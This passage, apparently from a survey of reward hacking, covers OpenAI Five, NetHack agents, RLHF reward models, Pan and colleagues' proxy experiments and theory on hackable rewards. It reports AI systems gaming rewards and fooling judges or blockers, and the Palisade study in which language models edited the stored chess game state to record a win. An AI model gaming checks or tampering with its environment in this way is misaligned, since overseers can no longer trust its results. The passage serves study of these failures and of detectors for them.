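A kill also brings gold and experience, which are rewarded separately, so the −0.6 penalty for the kill keeps the total reward from becoming too large.

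Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping and say its guarantees do not apply. For example, a hero keeps the reward for gold after spending or losing the gold, so no later penalty cancels it, as with the circling bicycle. At the start of a game, 833 units of gold earn a hero as much reward as winning.

Three adjustments reduce the danger:

- Each hero's reward has the average reward of the enemy heroes subtracted from it, so two teams that quietly collect gold side by side both get nothing.
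- Every reward except the one for the final result shrinks as the game goes on, by a factor of 0.6 for every 10 minutes.
- A setting called team spirit, τ, shares rewards among teammates. A hero with its own reward ρ receives (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄, where ρ̄ is the team's average. OpenAI raised τ during training, because individual rewards make fighting skills easier to learn at first and shared ones fit the real goal.

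By a rough calculation, the factor that scales down the points for gold protects the incentive to finish a game once about 22 minutes have passed. The calculation assumes a team that can win whenever it likes and whose heroes each gain 200 more gold per minute than the enemies do. After 40 minutes the factor is 0.6⁴, or 0.13, so another minute of collecting gold earns 200 × 0.006 × 0.13 = 0.16 points. With a discount horizon of 12 minutes, delaying a 5-point win by a minute loses about 0.4 points, so the team should finish the game. Ignoring the points for buildings, the gain and the loss are equal at about 22 minutes, and before that the team would do better to wait. This would be a problem for someone who wanted quick wins, but the team could still win later.

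OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 program, for ten months using about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation (about 7 × 10²² operations). In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 online games against the public, though the humans quit early in more than 40% of those games.

Berner and colleagues also tried a smaller run that rewarded only the result. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of the time. The run reached 155, compared with about 105 for a hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat OG. It learned much more slowly than a run of the same size with the shaping rewards, and played the opening worse. It also looked an hour ahead rather than three minutes, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The shaping seems to have greatly reduced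 the training needed, but it is unclear from this run whether a pure win reward would eventually have reached the same level.

The shaping rewards kept working throughout the project. OpenAI chose them at the start and made only minor changes afterwards, while the program's skill, measured only by games won, rose over the ten months. A second training run in the final set-up used 150 petaflop/s-days and the same kind of reward, and the resulting program beat the finished OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. It was still improving when OpenAI stopped the run, so nobody has found a point at which optimizing this reward further makes the program win less often.

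Self-play probably contributed as much as the choice of weights. A team that collected gold instead of trying to win would soon face a copy of itself that attacked its towers, and would lose both the game and the points for its buildings. In CoastRunners, by contrast, no opponent gained reward when the boat circled.

The problems that did appear were cases of weak play. For a time, all five heroes walked down one of the map's three lanes together and fought whoever they met. This earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team gave up the resources in the other lanes. OpenAI added a penalty for leaving an assigned lane, though a later test suggested that the program might have learned to spread out without it.

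### Score and progress in NetHack

NetHack has no such opponent, and its score is a weaker guide to winning. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the research version of the game, notes that experts can win while deliberately keeping their score low. On one public server, winning games scored anywhere from the low hundreds of thousands to tens of millions. The paper still recommends the score as a sensible measure of gradual progress.

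The 2021 NetHack Challenge ranked entries by score. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports that many teams raised their scores at the expense of going deeper into the dungeon. People wrote the best entries by hand, so part of the optimizer was human. These programs had a median score three times that of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning.

According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the winning competition entry, autoascend, stayed on the first dungeon level until its character reached experience level 8, then descended quickly. It stayed to prepare, which suggests that at least some agents stay near the surface because they are too weak to go deeper. The best entries' median score was several orders of magnitude below that of a typical winning human, so none came near the range where score and winning diverge most.

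*BALROG* (2024), a set of game tests for language models, replaces the game score with an estimate based on human game records. It calculates how often human players who reached the same dungeon level as the model went on to win, does the same for experience level, and uses the higher rate. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains its agents on the game score but uses the BALROG measure as its main measure of progress.

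Keeping the measure out of training is a good idea because it would probably fail as a reward. If 10% of the people who reach some deep level go on to win, an agent trained on the measure could run straight down the stairs, get credit for a 10% chance of winning and die a few turns later. The people behind that 10% figure mostly arrived well prepared. The agent could also stay in one place to gain experience levels, since the measure counts only the higher of the figures for depth and experience level.

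### Language models asked to win at chess

In 2025, researchers at Palisade Research gave language models access to a computer and told them to win against a chess engine. Some models altered the stored state of the game instead of outplaying the engine. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues) reports that OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before acting, often did this without being prompted to. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

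The engine was Stockfish, which is much stronger than any human player or any model in the study. Another model, o1-preview, wrote in its reasoning while losing that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game" (quoted in Schneier, *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*).

Newer models still struggle to win honestly. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) tested models in 20 games each against a weakened Stockfish, with moves chosen from lists of candidates. Even against an engine limited to a rating of 1320, about the level of a casual club player, five of the six models typically ended in positions about as hopeless as those of random play. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was competitive with a 2200-rated engine, still far weaker than Stockfish at full strength. When a model has almost no chance of winning honestly, even an unreliable way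 of tampering with the game gives it a better chance of a recorded win.

Critics of the Palisade study object that the models had a command line and an instruction to win, so they could reasonably treat the computer's files as part of the puzzle. One reply is that the rules of chess are well known, and most of the models followed them by default. The instruction was ambiguous enough to make the models' intentions hard to judge, but the gap it left is clearer, because a file can record a win that was not reached by legal moves.

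This case also differs from the others because the researchers did not train the models on the task, so the experiment cannot show how much optimization a chess reward would withstand. Anyone who trained a model on this task would be rewarding whatever the file recorded. To make the reward exact again, a separate program that the model cannot modify would have to store the board and reject illegal moves, much as Lenat protected part of Eurisko's code from its own heuristics.

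## The first learned rewards in games, 2017 to 2023

People can recognise a good backflip without being able to write a formula for one. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on such judgements instead of a written rule. People compared short video clips of an agent, and a neural network called a reward model learned to predict their choices. The agent then trained on the network's predictions. Atari games were a convenient test because researchers could hide the score from the agent, then use it to check how well the agent had played.

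### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, run three processes side by side:

1. The agent plays, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the predicted reward.
2. A person sees pairs of clips from this play, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls a tie or says that the two are impossible to compare.
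3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit the choices so far.

The reward model assigns a number to each moment of play. If these numbers add up to R(A) over clip A and R(B) over clip B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning pairwise choices into scores. As in chess's Elo ratings, only the difference between two scores matters. If clip A totals 2 and clip B totals 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that A is preferred, the same chance Elo gives a player rated 174 points above an opponent.

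Training minimizes a loss equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Picking B, the less likely choice, therefore changes the network more, raising the rewards it predicts for moments like those in B and lowering them for moments like those in A. Christiano and colleagues also assume that one answer in ten is random, since people make careless mistakes even on easy pairs. This lowers the predicted chance of picking A from 73% to 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or 71%.

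The loss constrains the network only on scenes similar to those people have judged. But the network gives any scene a score, and the agent trains to reach the highest-scoring scenes, whether or not anyone has compared them.

Atari screens also display the score, so a reward model could predict the reward just by reading it. Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle to prevent this. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) tested reward models trained with the score visible. When the score was removed, the Seaquest model's output became noisy, while the Breakout model's output did not change.

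With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents improved on most of the seven Atari games tested. In Q\*bert, though, they never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, agents learned better from human judgements than from the score. Random driving seldom passes another car, so the agent learned little from the score, but people preferred any progress towards passing one. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip.

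### Endless rallies and a hand in front of the camera

In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons between clips of play at the start of training instead of throughout. The judge was a program that preferred whichever clip earned more reward in the game, so it made no mistakes. Even so, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of strokes.

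The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, probably because a beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so early clips contain many lost points and hardly any won ones. Suppose the model assigns −1 to losing a point and 0 to winning one. An endless rally and a 21–0 victory then both have a predicted reward of 0, and any game in which the agent loses a point has less, so rallying forever is one of the best policies. Comparisons collected later in training would have included won points and could have corrected the model.

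OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object, with people judging clips of its attempts. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Dharna and colleagues point out that the judges saw the scene from a single viewpoint.

More comparisons of the same kind would have made this worse, because the reward model was predicting people's choices correctly and people would have kept approving the false grasp. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The post does not report how long the robot had trained, so this case can't be used to estimate how much optimization it took to fool the judges.

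### A network that blocks actions

Saunders and colleagues used human judgement to block actions rather than score them. A person watched an agent play a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours and stopped it whenever it was about to take a forbidden action. A network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these interventions and replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. Each time it blocked an action, it substituted a safe one and penalized the agent. The Blocker is a classifier, but like a frozen reward model, it received no new judgements while the agent kept learning.

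The researchers chose one forbidden outcome for each of three games:

| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with the Blocker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | Paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Never happened |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | Never happened |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without oversight, agents did the forbidden thing more than ten thousand times in each game.

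Road Runner was harder partly because its forbidden outcomes looked more varied. The agent also gained more from dying, since a death on the first level let it collect more points there. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths low for 16 million frames. The agent then learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. This probably looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data, and the death rate rose to 0.002 per frame. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the network, which cut the rate to 0.0001 per frame.

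In Pong the agent had nothing to gain from moving its paddle to the bottom, so the perfect record there is weaker evidence than it looks. However, Saunders and colleagues also tested the Pong Blocker on an agent that had previously earned reward for entering the forbidden area, and it stopped that agent every time. The rule was also very simple, since it depended only on the position of one paddle.

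In a comparison of blocking with a large penalty alone, agents that received only the penalty never stopped causing forbidden outcomes. In Pong, this happened because the agent's network forgot what it had learned about the danger after a long period of safe play, so the agent had to try the forbidden move again.

Labelling takes longer as agents get better at avoiding mistakes. The Pong Blocker needed about 120 examples of forbidden moves. A beginner agent attempted one in every 166 observations, and a person took 0.8 seconds to label each observation, so collecting the examples took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or 4.4 hours. With an agent that attempted one in every 100,000 observations, it would have taken about 110 days.

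### Nine games with live and frozen reward models

The clearest test of whether fresh judgements matter is *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). Agents trained on nine games for 50 million steps each, which is the standard 200 million frames at four frames per step. Each agent first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained on a reward model that received up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest at a decreasing rate. Each comparison involved two 25-step clips, so the judgements covered at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7% of the agent's experience.

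Most of the judges were simulated by a program that compared the points earned in the two clips. This made it possible to run many experiments and to separate errors in the reward model from errors of judgement. The table below gives the average game scores of the same learning algorithm when trained on rewards learned from simulated judges and when trained on the real scores.

| Game | Trained on a learned reward | Trained on the game score |
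| --- | --- | --- |
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the learned reward did worse in seven of the nine games, but the comparison is unequal because the agents in the second column received the true reward at every step.

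Seaquest had the largest gap, and some of it came from the researchers' set-up. To avoid giving the agent hints, they had removed the signal that ends a game and made the simulated judge apply a small penalty instead. An agent that stayed under water until its air ran out gained more from the extra shooting time than it lost through the penalty, so it never learned to surface. Comparisons also convey little about the size of a difference, since 10 points against 11 produces the same answer as 10 against 100. The reward model therefore undervalued bringing divers to the surface, much as clipping made a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man worth no more than a pellet.

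For the frozen test, Ibarz and colleagues took the final reward model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had learned alongside them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and as training went on, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

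These agents failed because the learned reward gave high values to bad play. Agents stuck in a sub-optimal loop would have missed predicted reward, but these agents kept finding more of it. A simulator bug is also unlikely, because the true score fell. The published training curves cover only one training run for each of the three games, so they show that the collapse can happen but not how often or how soon it usually does.

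Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When they kept collecting new comparisons during training, the score sometimes dropped while predicted reward rose, especially if the labels contained errors, but it recovered. Once the agent used an exploit often, it also appeared often in the clips being compared, and the judge could mark it down. Repeated labelling later became a standard method for language models as well.

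### Standing at the top of the ladder

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained on the frozen reward model climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. In the detective game Private Eye, the agent walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains both failures as cases in which a learned reward function rewards a step towards the goal as if that step were the goal.

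A small error of this kind can be enough. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps on average to reach the top of a ladder, loses 1 point for the one step it spends there, and then takes one more step to collect a key worth 100 points before starting again. A round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for a step at the top of the ladder is 5 instead of −1. A full round then has a predicted reward of 105, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the top has a predicted reward of 5 per step. The best policy under the learned reward is to stay there forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible. The error does so much damage because the agent can stay at the top indefinitely but can collect the key only about once every 102 steps.

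Marklund and colleagues trace such errors to the way people choose between clips, which may reflect what they expect to happen afterward as well as what the clip shows. They prove that if people compare single moves from the same position in this way, the fitted reward equals the position's value (the reward a good player can expect from there on) plus a constant. The learned reward adds this full value again at every step, whereas using the same value as the potential in potential-based shaping would do no harm.

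This cannot fully explain the results with the frozen models. Ibarz and colleagues chose each model from the best of several runs but had only one run per game with human judges, so the models seem to have come from runs with simulated judges, which compared clips only by the points already earned in them. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were badly timed. If clips that end with the agent taking the key usually also show the ladder, the comparisons don't show which moment earned the points, and the model can spread the reward over both. An agent that stops on the ladder then gets part of the reward without fetching the key.

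Human judges did better than simulated ones in only one game, Beamrider. They did about equally well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. People tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This anticipation produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where agents repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, people also penalised deaths, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. Between 5% and 10% of human labels were mistakes, which significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge but not in most other games.

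People kept supplying these comparisons throughout training, so the finding that fresh labels prevent persistent hacking does not always hold. Fresh labels correct a reward model that predicts the judges' preferences incorrectly, but they don't help when the judges themselves prefer the wrong behavior, as with the robot hand.

An agent's behavior in Pong depends heavily on where its reward comes from. Agents trained on the score learn to win, but in one study, agents trained on a reward model fitted only to early play sometimes rallied forever. In another, by Ibarz and colleagues, human judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes favored letting the ball past to get an easy hit after the restart. The two studies used different learning algorithms but the same game and score.

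In Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore's stronger search greatly raised the game score when the score was the reward. With a frozen learned reward instead, further training lowered the score, even though the optimizer was much weaker than Go-Explore.

### A language model's preferences in NetHack

By 2023 researchers were also using language models as judges. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to compare pairs of short messages from NetHack, such as "The door opens." They fitted a reward model to its answers with the Bradley-Terry formula and kept the reward model fixed while agents trained.

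The reward function includes one precaution against loops. It divides the reward for a message by the number of times the message has appeared in the episode, raised to some power. If that power were 1, seeing a message 1,000 times would earn only about 7.5 times as much as seeing it once, so an agent would gain little by repeatedly opening and closing the same door.

Agents trained only on this learned reward got higher NetHack scores than agents trained with the same algorithm on the score itself. The score-trained agents rushed down into the dungeon, where stronger monsters killed them. The others killed more monsters near the surface, gained experience and lived longer. This supports the view that weak learning explains much of the poor play under NetHack's score, since the same algorithm could learn a policy that scored higher. The language model's instructions mentioned killing monsters,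 collecting gold and going deeper, but it also did well without these hints. Agents trained on both rewards combined scored highest.

The combination failed in another task, which gave 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives at least five levels down. Agents trained on both rewards were credited with success about 30% of the time, yet they almost never left the first level. They waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until they met a monster called a yellow mold, then killed and ate it. Eating it makes the player hallucinate and see monsters as other characters. The agents then approached another monster without attacking it. If they survived long enough, it took on the appearance of the oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it as the real one.

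The hand-written task reward was flawed because it depended on what the screen displayed. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the trick, because they could not survive long enough to reach the mold and exploit it. With the learned reward added, agents learned to survive, which in effect made the optimizer stronger. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", since neither reward led to the trick by itself.

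They then reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing their meaning much. Agents trained on the resulting reward, again together with the task reward, learned to go down through the dungeon to the real oracle. With the original instructions and a corrected check that ignored hallucinated oracles, agents still completed the task, though less often.

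## Experiments that varied the strength of the optimizer, 2021 to 2024

The NetHack agents that passed off a hallucinated monster as the oracle did so only after a second reward had made them better at surviving. This suggests that stronger agents exploit flaws that weaker ones miss, but the reward changed along with the agents' skill, so we can't tell which change led to the exploit. Most older cases are even weaker evidence because each involves only one reward and one optimizer. The CoastRunners reward failed and OpenAI Five's did not, but the projects also differed in other ways, including the game and OpenAI Five's training against copies of itself. People also retell failures more often than uneventful runs.

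To test whether a stronger optimizer causes a proxy reward to fail, researchers must keep the environment and the proxy fixed, strengthen only the optimizer, and measure the true reward at each strength. Pan and colleagues did this for nine proxy rewards.

### Nine proxies in four environments

They used three simulations of practical problems and one Atari game:

- **Traffic.** The agent controls a few cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. It sees the position and speed of each of its cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and it sets the acceleration.
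- **Epidemic response.** The agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing rules in a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. It sees daily test results but not the true number of infections.
- **Glucose control.** Every five minutes the agent chooses an insulin dose for a simulated patient with Type 1 diabetes, using four hours of past readings and doses.
- **River Raid.** The agent sees the screen and chooses one of 18 actions.

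The proxies differ from the true reward in three ways. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong weights. A proxy with an ontological misspecification uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures only part of what matters, such as the speed of cars near the merge.

| Environment | How the proxy differs | Type | True reward fell as networks grew | Phase transition |
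| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalizes harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
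| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Penalizes jerky movement too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| River Raid | Penalizes shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. Four of those falls were phase transitions, in which the agent's behaviour changed suddenly once its network passed a certain size. Only one of the four misweighted proxies failed, compared with four of the other five. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because a misweighted proxy still gives the agent some reason to avoid every kind of harm. Pan and colleagues built all nine proxies to be wrong, so the count doesn't measure how often a designer's honest attempt would fail.

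They strengthened agents mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, depending on the environment. They also trained River Raid agents for longer, let traffic agents choose their acceleration more precisely, and gave epidemic agents better information by testing more of the population.

All three changes lowered the true reward, though more testing lowered it only slightly. With finer control or more testing, the agents earned about as much proxy reward as before. A stronger optimizer should earn more proxy reward, so these two results support the general claim less than they first appear to. The agents may have moved between policies with similar proxy scores, some of which happened to be worse for the true objective.

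### The car that stops merging

In the best-known phase transition, traffic agents with small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there a little, while agents with larger networks parked their cars on the ramp. Parking the cars raised the average speed but did not produce the short commutes that the designers wanted.

A made-up example shows how a stopped car can raise the average speed. Suppose twenty cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 cars travel at 27 metres per second. If it stays stopped, the other twenty travel at 30, and the average is 20 × 30 / 21 = 28.6 metres per second. At these speeds, stopping gives a higher average whenever there are more than nine highway cars for each stopped car.

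Commute times lead to the opposite conclusion. On a 3-kilometre road, merging gives every driver a commute of 111 seconds. If the car stops instead, each of the twenty highway drivers saves 11 seconds, but the stopped car's delay cancels out their combined saving once its own trip has lasted 333 seconds. After that, the average commute keeps getting longer.

The proxy reward rose sharply at the transition, which rules out a weak agent stuck in a loop. It is less clear why the small networks didn't learn to brake all the time. Even a tiny network can represent that policy, so the small agents probably failed to find it. Stopping may have looked bad at first because it lowers the average speed until the highway traffic has had time to speed up.

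Such a sudden change is hard to predict from the behavior of weaker agents. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from visible trends will not catch every case of reward hacking.

Two of the other failures depend heavily on the choice of true objective. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true reward also penalized the political damage from imposing rules while hospitals still looked quiet. A designer who cared only about health and the economy would have preferred the larger networks.

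In the glucose simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, which might be the priority for a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saved money only if it took fewer than about 4,200 extra units.

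*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reversed the roles, with health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritized keeping insulin costs low. Few people would dispute that this failed too, because the simulated patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range.

### Two River Raid proxies and two yardsticks

The "pacifist" proxy in River Raid rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the ordinary game score, which gives points for destroying enemies. Both rewards rose as the agents' networks got larger, even though the two seem to conflict. Agents with larger networks generally flew better. They shot less and survived much longer, and they earned points by passing checkpoints.

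Some of these agents used the bug that freezes the plane at the start of the level. A frozen plane can stay alive without shooting, so freezing may well be the policy that scores highest on this proxy in the unmodified simulator. If so, the proxy stayed aligned only because most agents never found that policy. A better search would probably make the results worse unless the bug were fixed. With the fix, the proxy looks sound over the range of network sizes tested.

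The other River Raid proxy was supposed to reward survival and smooth flying, but it penalized jerky movement too little. Pan and colleagues mark it as safe because the true reward did not fall as networks grew. But when they trained an agent for longer, both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising.

Network size limits what an agent can learn, and training time affects how much of that it learns. A large network that stops training early may never reach the point where the proxy does harm. A proxy can therefore withstand a large increase in one and still fail when the other increases. If failures under longer training count, six of the nine proxies failed. Pan and colleagues report no test of longer training for the other three proxies marked as safe, so those have passed only the test of larger networks.

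### High correlations and weak detectors

Pan and colleagues found that reward hacking can occur even when the proxy is highly correlated with the true reward. They took two versions of each agent, one from the first 1% of training and one from the point where it earned the most proxy reward. They ran 30 episodes with each version and calculated the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. The correlation was lower for the later versions but usually still high, even for proxies that failed. Only the merging car's proxy had a negative correlation.

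Proxy and true scores can be highly correlated across one agent's episodes even when reward hacking occurs. Suppose a weak agent plays three episodes with proxy scores of 1, 2 and 3 and true scores of 5, 6 and 7. A strong agent gets proxy scores of 6, 7 and 8 and true scores of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect for each agent because its luckier episodes score higher on both measures. Yet the strong agent's average proxy score is 5 points higher than the weak agent's, and its average true score is 4 points lower.

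The true reward may be impractical to measure often, so a monitor would have to recognise the failure from the agent's behaviour. Pan and colleagues created a test of this called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must judge whether another policy is acceptable or problematic. Their detectors measure how much the unknown policy's actions differ from what the trusted policy would have done in the situations the unknown policy encounters.

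The table gives the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. Both detectors use the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

| Task | Average difference in actions | Range of differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge, misweighted | 81.0% | 76.2% |
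| Merge, wrong scope | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed instead of commute time | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither detector worked well on every task. A third detector, which averaged a different distance, scored 45.2% on the epidemic task, slightly worse than guessing. The samples were also small. The first task has only seven problematic and three acceptable policies, so a score of 81% means the detector put 17 of 21 pairs in the right order.

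### Why almost every proxy can fail

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe however the agent searches. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and increasing one can never decrease the other.

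Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and skipping the kitchen can at most cancel that gain, so the owner is never worse off. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. Cleaning just the attic earns 1 proxy point and cleaning the other two rooms earns none, but the owner would rather have the two rooms clean.

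The two-room proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, while policy B cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. A learner that switched from B to A would raise its proxy score from 0.5 to 0.6 but lower its true score from 1.5 to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general in Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem applies if the set of available policies contains an open set, roughly a policy and every small variation on it. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same return and so provides no training signal.

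The proof uses the fact that a policy's average return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Each policy can be represented as a point in the space of these visit counts, where each reward has one direction in which it rises fastest. When two rewards have different directions, some small step increases one and decreases the other, and the agent only needs room to take that step.

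Limiting the policies to those that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to those that are nearly deterministic, does not prevent hacking, because small variations are still possible. But if the set of policies is finite and contains at least two with different visit counts, then for any true reward there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without being useless. The fully deterministic cleaning robot is an example. Potential-based shaping is safe even for the full set of policies, because it never changes their ranking.

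The theorem does not show that training on a hackable proxy will go wrong. OpenAI Five's rewards did not rank policies exactly by their chance of winning, so they were almost certainly hackable in this sense, yet the program's win rate kept improving for ten months. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it also counts harmless cases in which a policy has a low proxy score but a very high true one. For example, a reward for washing dishes would discourage an agent from solving climate change, but this does not matter because an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to do that.

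### Why the true reward rises before it falls

The theorem also does not explain why the true reward so often improves at first. Karwowski and colleagues explain this with the same geometry. In the space of visit counts, all the possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces. Training moves the policy through this shape, roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the shape the policy can move freely, and the true reward rises too if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

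In a made-up example, a robot cleans the kitchen with probability x and waxes the hall with probability y. The owner wants a clean kitchen but dislikes a slippery hall, so the true reward is x − y/2. The designer thought that the owner liked wax, so the proxy is x + y/2. The possible policies form a square. The proxy rises fastest when x grows twice as fast as y, so a robot that starts with both probabilities at 0.5 takes the following path:

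| Point on the path | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Edge of the square | 1 | 0.75 | 1.375 | 0.625 |
| Best policy for the proxy | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The proxy reward and the true reward both rise until the robot always cleans the kitchen. After that, only more waxing can raise the proxy, and the true reward falls by a third of its earlier gain.

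In larger problems the path meets many faces and can turn at each one. As training goes on, the path points further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy gains less per unit of distance and the true reward becomes more likely to fall. A fall is less likely if the proxy and the true reward have similar directions.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small grid worlds, tree-shaped mazes and randomly generated environments. For each run they drew two random rewards, took one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to get ten proxies. The true reward fell under stronger optimization in 19.3% of experiments, but that share depends on their choice of mixtures, some of which were very close to the true reward. Proxies further from the true reward produced larger falls, which tended to begin earlier. The number of states made no clear difference.

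The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop as soon as

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector).

In the waxing example, the angle is 53 degrees and the proxy's length is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12, so the threshold is 0.8 × 1.12 = 0.89. The proxy gains 1.12 per unit of distance on the way to the edge and 0.5 along the edge. Because 0.5 is below the threshold, the rule stops the robot at the edge, where the true reward is highest on this path.

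The rule protects against every true reward within the angle θ, so it often stops too early. If the owner liked wax a little and the true reward was x + y/4, stopping at the edge would give up about 0.06 points. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward but lost 10% to 44% of it on average, depending on the type of environment. These averages include the roughly four in five experiments in which the true reward would not have fallen even without the rule, so the rule makes most sense where a fall would do serious harm.

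The method also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle. If the true reward lies outside that limit, the method may not protect the designer. Estimating the visit counts can take a lot of computation in large environments.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

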